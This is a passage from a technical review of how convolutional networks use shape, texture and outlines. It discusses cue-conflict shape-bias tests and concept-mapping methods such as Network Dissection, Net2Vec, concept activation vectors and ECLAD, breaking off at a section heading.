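Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images and showed them to ten people and four networks. They defined shape bias as

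shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. If a network chooses the shape 100 times, the texture 300 times and something else 880 times, its shape bias is 100/400, or 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the design in which the Circuits researchers found curve and boundary detectors. A network can evidently have such detectors and still classify a cat with elephant texture as an elephant.

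The preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 with very small receptive fields. A BagNet with receptive fields of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full network. When both were trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet using patches too small to contain more than a short piece of an outline, so training on ImageNet does little to make it learn whole shapes.

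### Problems with the shape-bias score

In these images, "texture" includes a lot of edge information. The Gram matrix discards the positions of features but keeps the features, many of which respond to edges and small curves. The texture can therefore contain recognisable pieces of another object's contour. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, using the example of a boat with the texture of a chair. A network that labels it "chair" may be responding to pieces of chair outline.

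They also point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills far more of the picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect by removing the texture from the background but not from the object. Shape-bias scores rose, although the shape had not changed. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the gain from training on repainted pictures. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has become better at recognising shapes, because the network may only have received, or responded to, less texture. The comparison with people has a weakness too, since Geirhos and colleagues' participants answered by clicking on icons, which Burgert and colleagues think could have steered them towards shape.

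The formula also leaves out how often a network is right at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network with 8% accuracy for shape and 2% for texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also object to the usual practice of considering only a few of the labels a network can give. For an image with a cat's shape, if the network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list turns a mistake into evidence that the network recognized the shape.

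Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained CNNs on the original cue-conflict images. Average accuracy was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the short list of labels, and 4% and 21% with the full list. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 40% with the short list and 16% with the full list, for the same networks and images. With the full list, the networks look more biased towards texture, but they also failed to recognise either object in about three quarters of the images.

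Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that shows one cue at a time. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. CNNs averaged 46% accuracy on the shape pictures and 63% on the texture pictures. This is good evidence that CNNs can use shape when it is clear and distinctive. The results don't show which cue they would use for a dog, because the two sets contain different objects.

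### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs in each test. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. They treat a 3 by 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, as removing global shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale.

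Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy some of them kept when the images were altered.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
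| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but nearly three quarters when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training greatly reduced ResNet-50's dependence on local shape, though EfficientNet, a compact CNN, remained about as dependent as the basic ResNet-50. In a larger test covering all 1,000 ImageNet categories, local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of them. The categories that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls.

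The table compares a milder suppression of texture with a stronger suppression of shape. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a nearly identical bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have caused a bigger drop. Shuffling also creates straight edges wherever two unrelated squares meet, and a 6 by 6 grid creates two and a half times as much of this false contour as a 3 by 3 grid. Some of the drop from 83.2% to 27.6% may come from these seams. The researchers acknowledge that their methods only reduce each cue and can introduce artefacts.

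The pictures matter as much as the method. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial photographs, it relied much more on texture, and on several sets of medical images it relied heavily on colour. It is too general to say that CNNs rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape, since the same architecture can do either.

### Scrambling the features instead of the picture

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, found a way to disturb the arrangement of an object's parts without creating seams. They trained CNNs whose last units had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide. They call this the effective receptive field, but they mean the full field. They then froze each network and trained a second one on its feature maps. The second network could combine features from across the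 whole picture.

In one version, it received the feature maps unchanged. In another, the researchers rearranged the positions of the responses in the same way for every picture. The features of a wheel, for example, would still be present but no longer next to those of the car door. If the arrangement of parts did not matter, both versions should have done equally well.

With the feature maps intact, the second network improved accuracy, especially for human-drawn sketches when the first network had a small receptive field. Scrambling the positions reduced the improvement for sketches and eliminated it for ImageNet and a set of animal photographs. Adding layers that could not combine neighbouring positions helped only slightly, so extra depth does not explain the result. CNNs can therefore learn to use the arrangement of parts, including in drawings that contain only contours.

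How much they do so depends on the category. In another test, the researchers scrambled the features only at test time and compared each category's score before and after. For the network with 11-pixel fields, ImageNet categories kept between 5% and 91% of their original score. Rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts among the most.

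The useful arrangements were fairly small, however. Even for sketches, increasing the field beyond 47 pixels, a square covering about 4% of the picture, improved accuracy only a little. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks used the global shape of objects. They suggest that parts of intermediate size are the most useful for classification, because a tiny piece of contour occurs in too many categories and a complete outline varies too much between examples.

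In a further test that supports this, the researchers repeatedly cropped a picture and enlarged the remainder until the network no longer recognised the object. Networks with large receptive fields could recognise objects from smaller crops than networks with small ones, for example from just a zebra's face. Their larger fields had apparently allowed them to learn more distinctive parts, and one such part was often enough to identify the object.

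### Strong edge responses and weak global shape

These experiments agree more than their titles suggest, because they mostly concern different things that people call shape. Baker and colleagues found that networks make little use of the overall outline but clear use of local contour. Farahat and colleagues found that networks use arrangements up to an intermediate size. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, squares of 75 pixels are large enough to leave many parts of that size whole, while squares of 37 pixels cut through them, which may be why the finer grid did so much more damage. None of the three found that standard ImageNet training makes a network depend heavily on an object's complete outline.

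A network could respond strongly to edges and still ignore the outline as a whole. Suppose each feature map has eight positions, and one unit responds to the claw of a hammer and another to its straight shaft. The claw unit gives 1 at one position, and the shaft unit gives 1 at three. ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps before classifying the picture, which would give 1/8 for the claw and 3/8 for the shaft. Breaking the hammer and rearranging the pieces would leave both averages the same, so a network that depended entirely on these contours would still classify the pieces as a hammer. Cutting teeth into the outline so that neither unit responds to its part would reduce both averages to zero.

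VGG-19 keeps the positions of its final features when it classifies, so it could in principle learn where the claw should be. Its classifications of the rearranged silhouettes suggest that it made little use of those positions.

The tests also measure different things about each cue. Silhouettes and Kim and colleagues' single-cue pictures test whether a cue is sufficient, and suppression tests whether it is necessary. Cue-conflict images test which cue determines the response when two disagree. A network may recognise a cat equally well from its fur or its ears, in which case either cue is sufficient and neither is necessary. People chose shape almost every time in the cue-conflict test, yet they lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when large squares were shuffled, because the pictures still contained enough other evidence. A network that loses little accuracy when a cue is suppressed may likewise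 still be able to use that cue.

### What answers can reveal about units

When a network correctly classifies an altered picture, the remaining information was enough to affect its answer. The black silhouettes in Baker and colleagues' test all had the same colour and background, so VGG-19 could only have told them apart by their contours. Some information about contours must therefore reach the network's output.

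Failure is less informative than success, because a network may represent a shape internally but give it too little weight to change the answer. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. Training on repainted pictures raises the same difficulty. It increased ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, which could be because the network developed new shape units or because it gave more weight to units like those it already had. The network's answers would look the same in either case.

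In these tests, the category units in VGG-19's final layer mostly failed to pick out bare outlines of their own objects. The correct unit was among the five strongest for only two of 40 drawings. But we can't apply this result to a "dog" unit halfway through the network, which may respond well to an outline even if later layers don't use that response.

We also can't tell from a network's answers where in the picture a unit was active. Two networks could both recognise a black silhouette of a camel, one from responses inside the outline and the other from responses on the white background beside it. To test for boundary spread, researchers could record the feature maps before and after giving the outline a sawtooth edge, and check whether the response beside the camel disappears when the network stops answering correctly.

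## Comparing concept maps with labelled objects in photographs

Researchers name many units by comparing their feature maps with masks that people have drawn around the objects in photographs. A program makes the comparison, so researchers can name every unit in a network instead of the few they have time to study. The comparison also accounts for where in the picture a unit responds, which classification tests cannot do. But it usually produces a single score, and a response along an object's outline can score the same as several other kinds of response.

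### How Network Dissection names a unit

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues treat each unit as a detector that marks the pixels of some concept, and look for the concept it marks best. To do this, they assembled Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most of the labels are exact to the pixel, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

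The method first runs all the images through the network and records the unit's feature maps. It then finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. Next, it enlarges each map to the size of the masks by bilinear interpolation, which adds some blur of its own, and marks every pixel that reaches the threshold. Finally, it compares the marked pixels with the masks for each concept:

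IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the set of pixels that unit k marks in image x, L(x) is the set of pixels with label c, and the bars give the number of pixels in a set. This is the IoU described earlier, except that the method adds up the pixel counts over many images before dividing.

The sums include every image that has a label of the same kind as c. The score for "dog" therefore also covers pictures with chairs and no dogs, so a unit that marks chairs as well as dogs gets a lower score. If a unit passes the 0.04 threshold for several concepts, it gets the name of the highest-scoring one.

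The best dog units in ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, all trained to recognise scenes, scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A train unit in ResNet-152 reached 0.293. To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether the name described most of those regions. They tested only AlexNet units that people could describe at all. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names.

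The names seem to belong to individual units. When the researchers replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, the number of different concepts they could detect fell by 80%. The mixtures contained the same information, so a later layer could have used them equally well.

Broden's six kinds of concept do not include outlines, so a unit that responds to outlines can only be labelled as something else or left unlabelled. The method labelled one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer "crosswalk", while people described it as responding to horizontal lines. A GoogLeNet unit labelled "airplane" also responds to white ellipsoids, which suggests that a smooth, pale shape is enough to activate it.

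People make similar choices when they name units by hand. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sort AlexNet's describable units by the kind of concept. Objects account for 114 of 194 in the fifth layer, but also 22 of 126 in the second, where the receptive field is at most 51 pixels wide. A unit there could respond to a whole button, but only to part of a larger object, such as a patch of its surface or a stretch of its outline.

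### What the threshold does to an outline

VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 196 positions, so a threshold of 0.5% keeps about one position per image on average. This discards most of the unit's activity, and the discarded activity may be what matters for outlines.

A thresholded mask can exaggerate a unit's response to an outline or hide it. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a unit's activation is 1.0 along a dog's outline and 0.6 inside it. The mask includes only the outline, although the unit also responded to the interior. If another unit's activation is 1.0 inside the dog and 0.6 on the background just beyond it, the mask includes only the dog and omits the response that spread past the boundary.

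The threshold also limits the score. If a unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, even if every marked pixel is on the object. For a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit could pass 0.04. So a unit can score low even when most of its response is on the object. A low score is also often well above chance. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, marks placed at random would score about 0.003.

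A low score can also occur when much of the unit's activity is outside the object. If the unit marks as many pixels as the masks contain, an IoU of 0.2 means that only a third of the marked pixels are on the object, and an IoU of 0.04 means that about 8% are. We need to know the sizes of both sets to tell these cases apart, and even then we would not know whether the misplaced pixels were next to the object or far from it.

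### Weighted sums of units

A concept may also be spread over several units, none of which marks it well. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned a weight for every unit in a layer, separately for each of 682 concepts in Broden. They applied Network Dissection's threshold to each unit and marked a position if

w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃ + … > 0

where each t is 1 if that unit exceeds its threshold at the position and 0 otherwise. Training adjusted the weights until the marked positions matched the masks as closely as possible. The researchers then measured the IoU on images they had held back.

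The weighted sum did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in its fifth. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or with objects that filled less than 1% of the image. For objects, scores peaked when the sum used about 16 of the fifth layer's 256 units. In networks trained on labelled images, weighted sums scored on average two to four times as high as single units.

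GoogLeNet's last layer, whose map is a 7 by 7 grid, scored lower than VGG-16's last convolutional layer, whose map is 14 by 14. But an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 map scored higher than VGG-16. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the difference to the map's resolution, although the two GoogLeNet layers also differ in depth.

A good match between a weighted sum of unit activations and a mask doesn't show that the units stop at the object's outline. Suppose that in the eight-pixel row from the beginning, where the object occupies pixels 5 to 8, one unit is active on pixels 4 to 8 and another responds to the background on pixels 1 to 4. With weights of +1 and −1, the sum is positive only on pixels 5 to 8, so its IoU is 1, while the first unit alone scores 0.8. The sum removes the spread across the boundary by subtracting the second unit's response to the background, so it could fail on a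 different background.

Net2Vec's score also penalises a unit less than Network Dissection's does for responding to every outline, because it adds up pixels only over images that contain the concept. If a unit marks the outlines of dogs and of chairs, the chairs lower its score for "dog" only when they share a picture with a dog. This may partly explain why about 15% of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. Each of these filters covers only 11 by 11 pixels, so it can't be recognising 20 kinds of object.

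### One vector per photograph

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN*, fitted a separate set of weights, which they call a local concept embedding, to each photograph. One set might separate a particular cat from a particular sofa. They used 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object masks, and fitted 3,212 embeddings for each layer they tested.

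They ran the older methods on the same photographs. For single units, they marked every position with an activation above zero. This is a much lower threshold than the top 0.5% used by Bau and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The table gives the average IoU at a middle layer, a deep layer and the last layer tested.

| Network | Type | Best single unit | Net2Vec | One embedding per photograph |
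|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Convolutional detector | 0.18, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.63, 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional classifier | 0.15, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.48 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional classifier | 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.61, 0.54 |
| DETR | Detector, convolutional then transformer | 0.18, 0.19, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.56, 0.59 | 0.75, 0.68, 0.64 |
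| ViT | Transformer classifier | 0.22, 0.20, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.52 |
| SWIN | Transformer classifier | –, 0.19, 0.20 | –, 0.33, 0.54 | –, 0.61, 0.55 |

Net2Vec's scores generally rise in deeper layers, while those of the per-photograph embeddings mostly fall. A plausible reason is that shallow layers have finer grids and plenty of detail for separating one object from its surroundings. A single set of weights can work for all cats only after the network has combined those details.

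The researchers tested each embedding on the photograph it was fitted to, so the last column should not be read as the accuracy of a detector. When a layer has more units than its map has positions, a weighted sum may be able to fit almost any mask, although the researchers argue that it is too simple to overfit badly. Fitting embeddings to masks taken from other photographs would show how much of the score comes from this flexibility. Flexibility can't explain all of the results, since averages of similar embeddings also worked on other photographs. The best-matching average outscored Net2Vec in 13 of the 17 layers in the table.

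Mikriukov and colleagues expect the embeddings to depend on the background, and consider this useful. An embedding for a cat on a sofa may represent fluffiness minus sofa, and one for a cat next to a dog may represent fluffiness minus dog. If so, an embedding's map may follow the cat's outline closely because the embedding represents the contrast between the cat and its surroundings. This is one of the three possible explanations given earlier for an outline response.

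### Convolutional networks and transformers

Vision transformers and convolutional networks score much the same in the table. ViT's Net2Vec scores are within 0.03 of EfficientNet's at every layer, and DETR's highest score, 0.75, comes from the convolutional part of the network. Transformers' maps could in principle behave differently at outlines, because transformers split a picture into patches and can pass information between distant patches, so they don't depend on a receptive field that grows layer by layer.

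SWIN's earliest layer is an apparent exception, averaging only 0.03 for per-photograph embeddings, but some of this low score reflects the fitting procedure rather than what the layer represents. In a preliminary test on 950 examples, the procedure failed completely for 96.7% of them at this layer. With different starting weights, the average rose from 0.02 to 0.18. SWIN also restricts each patch to a local window at first, which may make objects hard to mark as a whole.

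The comparison has other confounds. The two detectors were trained on MS COCO with object locations, while the four classifiers were trained on ImageNet with one label per picture. The networks also differ in size, from 5.3 million weights (EfficientNet) to 86.6 million (ViT). Similar scores don't mean that convolutional networks and transformers make the same errors at outlines, because IoU doesn't record where an error lies.

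The size of the objects may matter more than the architecture. The researchers also tested 165 photographs of capybaras, mostly close-ups, which none of the networks had seen in training. Embeddings for the convolutional part of DETR averaged 0.91 on these, compared with 0.75 on MS COCO. A map that covers a square object and extends 16 pixels past each side scores 0.69 if the object is 160 pixels wide, but 0.25 if it is 32 pixels wide. The same spread can therefore make a map look much worse in a dataset with smaller objects.

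### Judging overshoot from published masks

Papers on concept maps usually show a few masks laid over photographs, but these are poor evidence of whether the maps extend beyond the objects. Mikriukov and colleagues remark that people can hardly see the difference between a map with an IoU of 0.4 and one with an IoU of 0.8. If a map covers a square object 100 pixels wide and extends past every side equally, it extends about 6 pixels at an IoU of 0.8 and about 29 pixels at 0.4.

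The pictures may also differ from the maps used to calculate the scores. Fong and Vedaldi applied the threshold before enlarging the map when they calculated scores, but enlarged the map first when they made the pictures because this looks smoother. The examples are often favourable too, as when Bau and colleagues show each unit's mask on the images that activate it most. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single unit for dogs had an IoU of zero on many images of dogs, often because no position passed the threshold. They therefore propose showing examples from across the range of scores.

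Even an exact measurement of the overshoot would depend on the quality of the human-drawn mask. One of the outliers Mikriukov and colleagues found among the capybaras had a mask that covered only the animal's contour, not its interior. A unit that responded only to outlines would have matched that mask very well.

### Probes that point at the wrong region

Researchers often train concept probes without masks. They collect pictures with and without a concept, such as a dog, record a layer's activations z for each picture, and train a linear classifier that predicts the concept is present when v · z + b > 0. They treat the weights v, called a concept activation vector (CAV), as the direction that represents the concept. The training labels indicate only whether a picture contains a dog, so the classifier can use anything that tends to appear with dogs.

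Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far good accuracy can mislead. They trained a probe on ResNet-50 for each of 148 kinds of object, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then trained a second probe to recognise 50 pictures that the first had misclassified as containing it. Although none of the second probe's training pictures contained the object, it detected the object in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing.

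The two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object. The second probe was bound to resemble the first to some extent, because the first had selected the second's training pictures. Some of the shared features may also belong to similar objects, such as the wheels of a truck for a car probe, rather than to the background. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy is a poor test of what a CAV represents, but it doesn't show where in the picture the misleading features are.

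For that, the researchers divided the probe's output among the positions in the feature map. Each position p gets

φ(p) = b/N + Σ v(c, p) × z(c, p)

where N is the number of positions and the sum runs over the units c. The values of φ add up to the probe's full output. The researchers kept the positive values and calculated the share of their total that fell inside the object's mask, which they call the segmentation score. They compared ordinary probes with probes trained to match the masks, and with simple averages of the two. For each kind, they also trained a version with the same weights at every position.

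| Probe | Accuracy | Share inside the object |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 16.1% |
| Classifier, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 18.6% |
| Average of classifier and mask-trained probe | 83.1% | 19.3% |
| The same average, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 20.5% |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 23.1% |
| Mask-trained, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 22.5% |

For the ordinary classifier, 84% of the positive evidence came from outside the object. Even for probes trained on masks, more than three quarters did. These percentages depend on object size, because if evidence were spread evenly over a picture, 90% of it would fall outside an object that fills a tenth of the picture. Differences between probes are therefore easier to interpret than the percentages, since all the probes were tested on the same objects.

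The maps show two different kinds of error, which the segmentation score treats alike. Car probes often responded to the wheels and the road around them, while building probes often responded to the upper corners of the picture. The corners are far from most of the building's outline, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that these probes detect sky using position information from padding. The response on the road is harder to explain. ResNet-50's map at this depth has 7 by 7 positions, each 32 pixels across, so activity on the road just below a car could be a response to the road itself, or a response to the car's lower edge that appears in the neighbouring cell.

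### Dividing the picture into zones

A made-up example shows how much these scores leave out. A square object 160 pixels wide sits in the middle of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. We divide the picture into four zones: the deep interior of the object, a band just inside its outline, a band just outside it, and the distant background. Each band is 16 pixels wide, the width of one cell in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The table shows how much of each zone each of three units marks.

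| | Centre unit | Outline unit | Context unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep interior (16,384 pixels) | 39% | 0% | 56% |
| Just inside (9,216 pixels) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Just outside (11,264 pixels) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Distant background (13,312 pixels) | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of marked pixels on the object | 100% | 45% | 45% |

All three units have an IoU of 0.25, which is higher than most single units achieve. The share of marked pixels on the object distinguishes the centre unit from the other two, but not the outline unit from the context unit, because both mark 9,216 pixels on the object and 11,264 outside it. Only the zones show that one follows the outline and the other responds to something elsewhere in the picture.

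High scores are also ambiguous. A map that covers this object and extends 16 pixels past every side has an IoU of 0.69, and one that stops 16 pixels short on every side has an IoU of 0.64. Most of the per-photograph averages in the earlier table are close to these two values, so they could come from maps that are too large, too small or a mixture.

Scoring the zones separately would also help distinguish the three claims about edges. A unit selective for the outline should be active in one or both bands and inactive in the deep interior. If the interior is also active and the activity continues into the outer band, the unit has boundary spread without a preference for edges. An object unit that responds most strongly at its edge should be active throughout the object, with a peak in the inner band. Researchers would have to average the raw activations in each zone to find this peak, because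 a threshold could remove the weaker interior response.

The zones alone would not show whether a response to an outline is specific to a particular object. To test this, researchers could apply the same zones to other objects in the same pictures, and compare responses to the outline with responses to strong edges deep inside the object. The test would work best if they also changed the background, which could rule out a response to something that usually appears next to the object.

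Bau and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi, Mikriukov and colleagues, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues all score maps by dividing the picture into the object and everything else, so we can't tell from their published scores how much of the error lies near the outline. Measuring this would need no new labels, since a program can draw bands along the outline from the existing masks. The objects would have to be large enough to have a deep interior, though. In the ResNet-50 layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so bands one cell wide would leave no interior in an object 64 pixels across.

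## Concept extraction on synthetic images with known outlines

Hand-drawn masks of objects in photographs are rarely exact, and many objects appear repeatedly in the same surroundings. Researchers can avoid both problems by building the images themselves. A program that pastes a letter B onto a textured background can record exactly which pixels belong to the letter, and it can make more images with the same background and no B. A response just outside the B is then unlikely to come from something that tends to appear with the letter.

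*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) used synthetic images with known outlines to test concept extraction methods. These methods search a network's activations for recurring patterns, and researchers then work out what each pattern corresponds to. They don't need a list of concepts to start from, as Network Dissection and concept probes do.

### One list of numbers per pixel

Their own method, also called ECLAD, begins by running an image through a trained network and saving the feature maps of four layers at different depths. It enlarges all the maps to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and stacks them. Each pixel then has a list of numbers, one for every unit in the four layers, which the researchers call a local aggregated descriptor. For VGG-16 they used the last four pooling layers, which have 128, 256, 512 and 512 units, so each descriptor contains 1,408 numbers.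 An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 descriptors. (*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) reuses these descriptors because they show where a concept is as well as what it is.)

The program then sorts the descriptors from up to 200 images per class into ten clusters. It uses a version of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each descriptor to the cluster with the closest average and then recalculates the averages. To draw a concept map, the program marks each pixel with its cluster. Each pixel belongs to exactly one cluster, so the pixels along an outline must be in the object's cluster, the background's cluster or a cluster of their own.

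Suppose each descriptor has only two numbers, one from a shallow layer with a fine grid and one from a deep layer with a coarse grid. Pixels in the letter have values (1, 1), and pixels far from it have (0, 0). Just outside the letter, the shallow layer already gives 0, but the deep layer still gives 0.8 because its response has spread. The table shows which cluster this pixel joins.

| Numbers compared | Distance to the letter's average | Distance to the background's average | Cluster |
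|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layer only | 0.2 | 0.8 | Letter |
| Both layers | 1.02 | 0.8 | Background |
| Both layers, with a third cluster that averages (0, 0.8) | 1.02 | 0.8 | The third cluster (distance 0) |

The network's activity is the same in all three rows. The researcher's choice of layers and number of clusters determines whether the pixel counts as part of the letter.

ECLAD also scores how much each cluster matters for the classification. At every pixel, it multiplies each number in the descriptor by its gradient, which is how much the class score would change if that number changed slightly, and adds up the products. It averages these sums over the cluster's pixels in images of one class and subtracts the average for all other images. It then divides each difference by the largest one, so the most important cluster scores 1. The program enlarges the gradients the same way as the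 activations, so importance can spread past an outline too.

### Letters on textured backgrounds

Posada-Moreno and colleagues made six datasets, each with two classes and 200 images per class.

| Dataset | Classes | How the classes differ |
|---|---|---|
| AB | A or B | Letter shape and fill (cork or plain green) |
| ABplus | A or B, among several other symbols | Letter shape and fill (aluminium foil or plain green) |
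| Big-Small | B, 100 or 40 pixels high | Size |
| CO | C or O, both with a foil texture | Right side of the letter |
| colorGB | A or B, in blue or green | Colour |
| isA | A or a letter from B to H, all blue | Letter shape |

Five of the datasets (all except isA) also include a plus sign that appears equally in both classes, so it should not affect the answer. A network can solve AB and ABplus from the fill alone, so a cluster that covers the A in AB is not evidence that the network uses the letter's outline. Likewise, colorGB requires only colour. CO and isA are better tests of shape because the letters in both classes have the same fill.

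The researchers trained five kinds of network (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG-16) on the six letter datasets and on two sets of industrial photographs with masks. They trained each network on each dataset from 20 random starting points, for a total of 800 runs. They then compared ECLAD with two earlier methods, ACE and ConceptSHAP. ACE cuts images into segments and clusters the network's responses to them. ConceptSHAP inserts a small layer into the network, trains it to preserve the network's accuracy, and treats each of the layer's dimensions as a concept.

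In a ResNet-34 trained on AB, ECLAD found separate clusters for the A, the B and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign a low importance. ACE found the B and the plus sign but not the A, and several of its concepts were patches of the same background. Two of ConceptSHAP's dimensions matched the B, and none matched the A or the plus sign.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to tell these symbols apart. The plus sign makes this doubtful, because the classification task did not require distinguishing it from anything. Even random filters would probably respond differently to its cotton texture and the orange-peel background. The paper's tests of ECLAD's settings do not include an untrained network, and testing one would show how many of the clusters depend on training. The importance scores are better evidence of what the network learned, since they depend on its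 classifications.

### Clusters along outlines and around letters

The researchers varied ECLAD's settings on two networks and illustrated the results with a DenseNet-121 trained on ABplus. When they used a single shallow layer, some clusters followed the sides of shapes. A somewhat deeper layer produced clusters that mixed yellow, green and black edges. These are plainly edge features and can't be named after any single symbol.

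Clusters from single deep layers picked out the letters but included wide halos around them, and they missed the plus sign and the asterisk. The first row of the two-number example shows the same kind of halo, where the deep layer alone puts a pixel outside the letter into the letter's cluster. Combining layers from different depths made the clusters fit the symbols more closely. With two or three layers, one cluster still followed edges. With four, the B still had a halo, but adding more layers removed it.

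The researchers used four layers in the main experiments to limit computation, so some of the clusters may also include a halo. They describe the halos from pictures and give no widths, so the results can't be compared with the calculated and measured reaches of units in other networks.

The number of clusters also affected what counted as part of a letter. With five clusters, the symbols X, + and * shared one. With 50, the B was split between several, including one for its centre and one for its surroundings, and these still had the highest importance scores. Someone who used fewer clusters might conclude that the response around the B was part of the network's B feature, while someone who used 50 might call it a separate feature. Clustering can't show which is right, because both describe the same network.

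Interpolation does not seem to cause most of the halo. The researchers enlarged the maps in three ways, one of which turns each value into a plain square, and found that only the roughness of the clusters' borders differed. But the squares from a deep layer are large and can themselves extend well past a letter.

The researchers suggest that clusters form around an object when the network treats its shape as important and its interior as unimportant. The response to the edges would then spread outwards through the later layers. This fits what is known about receptive fields, but they did not test it. One possible test would be to compare solid letters with hollow ones.

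A ResNet-18 trained on CO produced a different kind of cluster, which covered the gap on the right of the C, where an O would have continued, and never overlapped the letter. The gap distinguishes the two classes, so this cluster may be a useful feature, but it would fail completely on a test that counted only pixels on the letter.

### Matching clusters to components with a distance

To find out automatically what a cluster represents, Posada-Moreno and colleagues compare its pixels with the exact mask of each component, such as the A or the background. An overlap score like IoU would give zero for the gap in the C, the same as for a cluster in a far corner of the image. They wanted a measure that could tell these apart, so they used

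D = Σ d(p, cluster) + Σ d(q, component)

The first sum covers every pixel p of the component, and d(p, cluster) is the distance from p to the nearest pixel in the cluster. The second sum covers every pixel q of the cluster and uses its distance to the component. D is zero when the two masks are identical. The researchers average D over all the images and match each cluster to the component with the smallest average.

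They tested the measure D by sliding one copy of a letter away from another. For the A, three overlap scores, including IoU, stopped changing once the copies no longer touched, at about 70 pixels, while D kept growing. For the O, the overlap scores improved briefly at around 40 pixels, because one side of the moving letter crossed the opposite side of the fixed one. D also increased steadily when they surrounded a letter with a band and moved the band outwards.

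### A disc with a band around its edge

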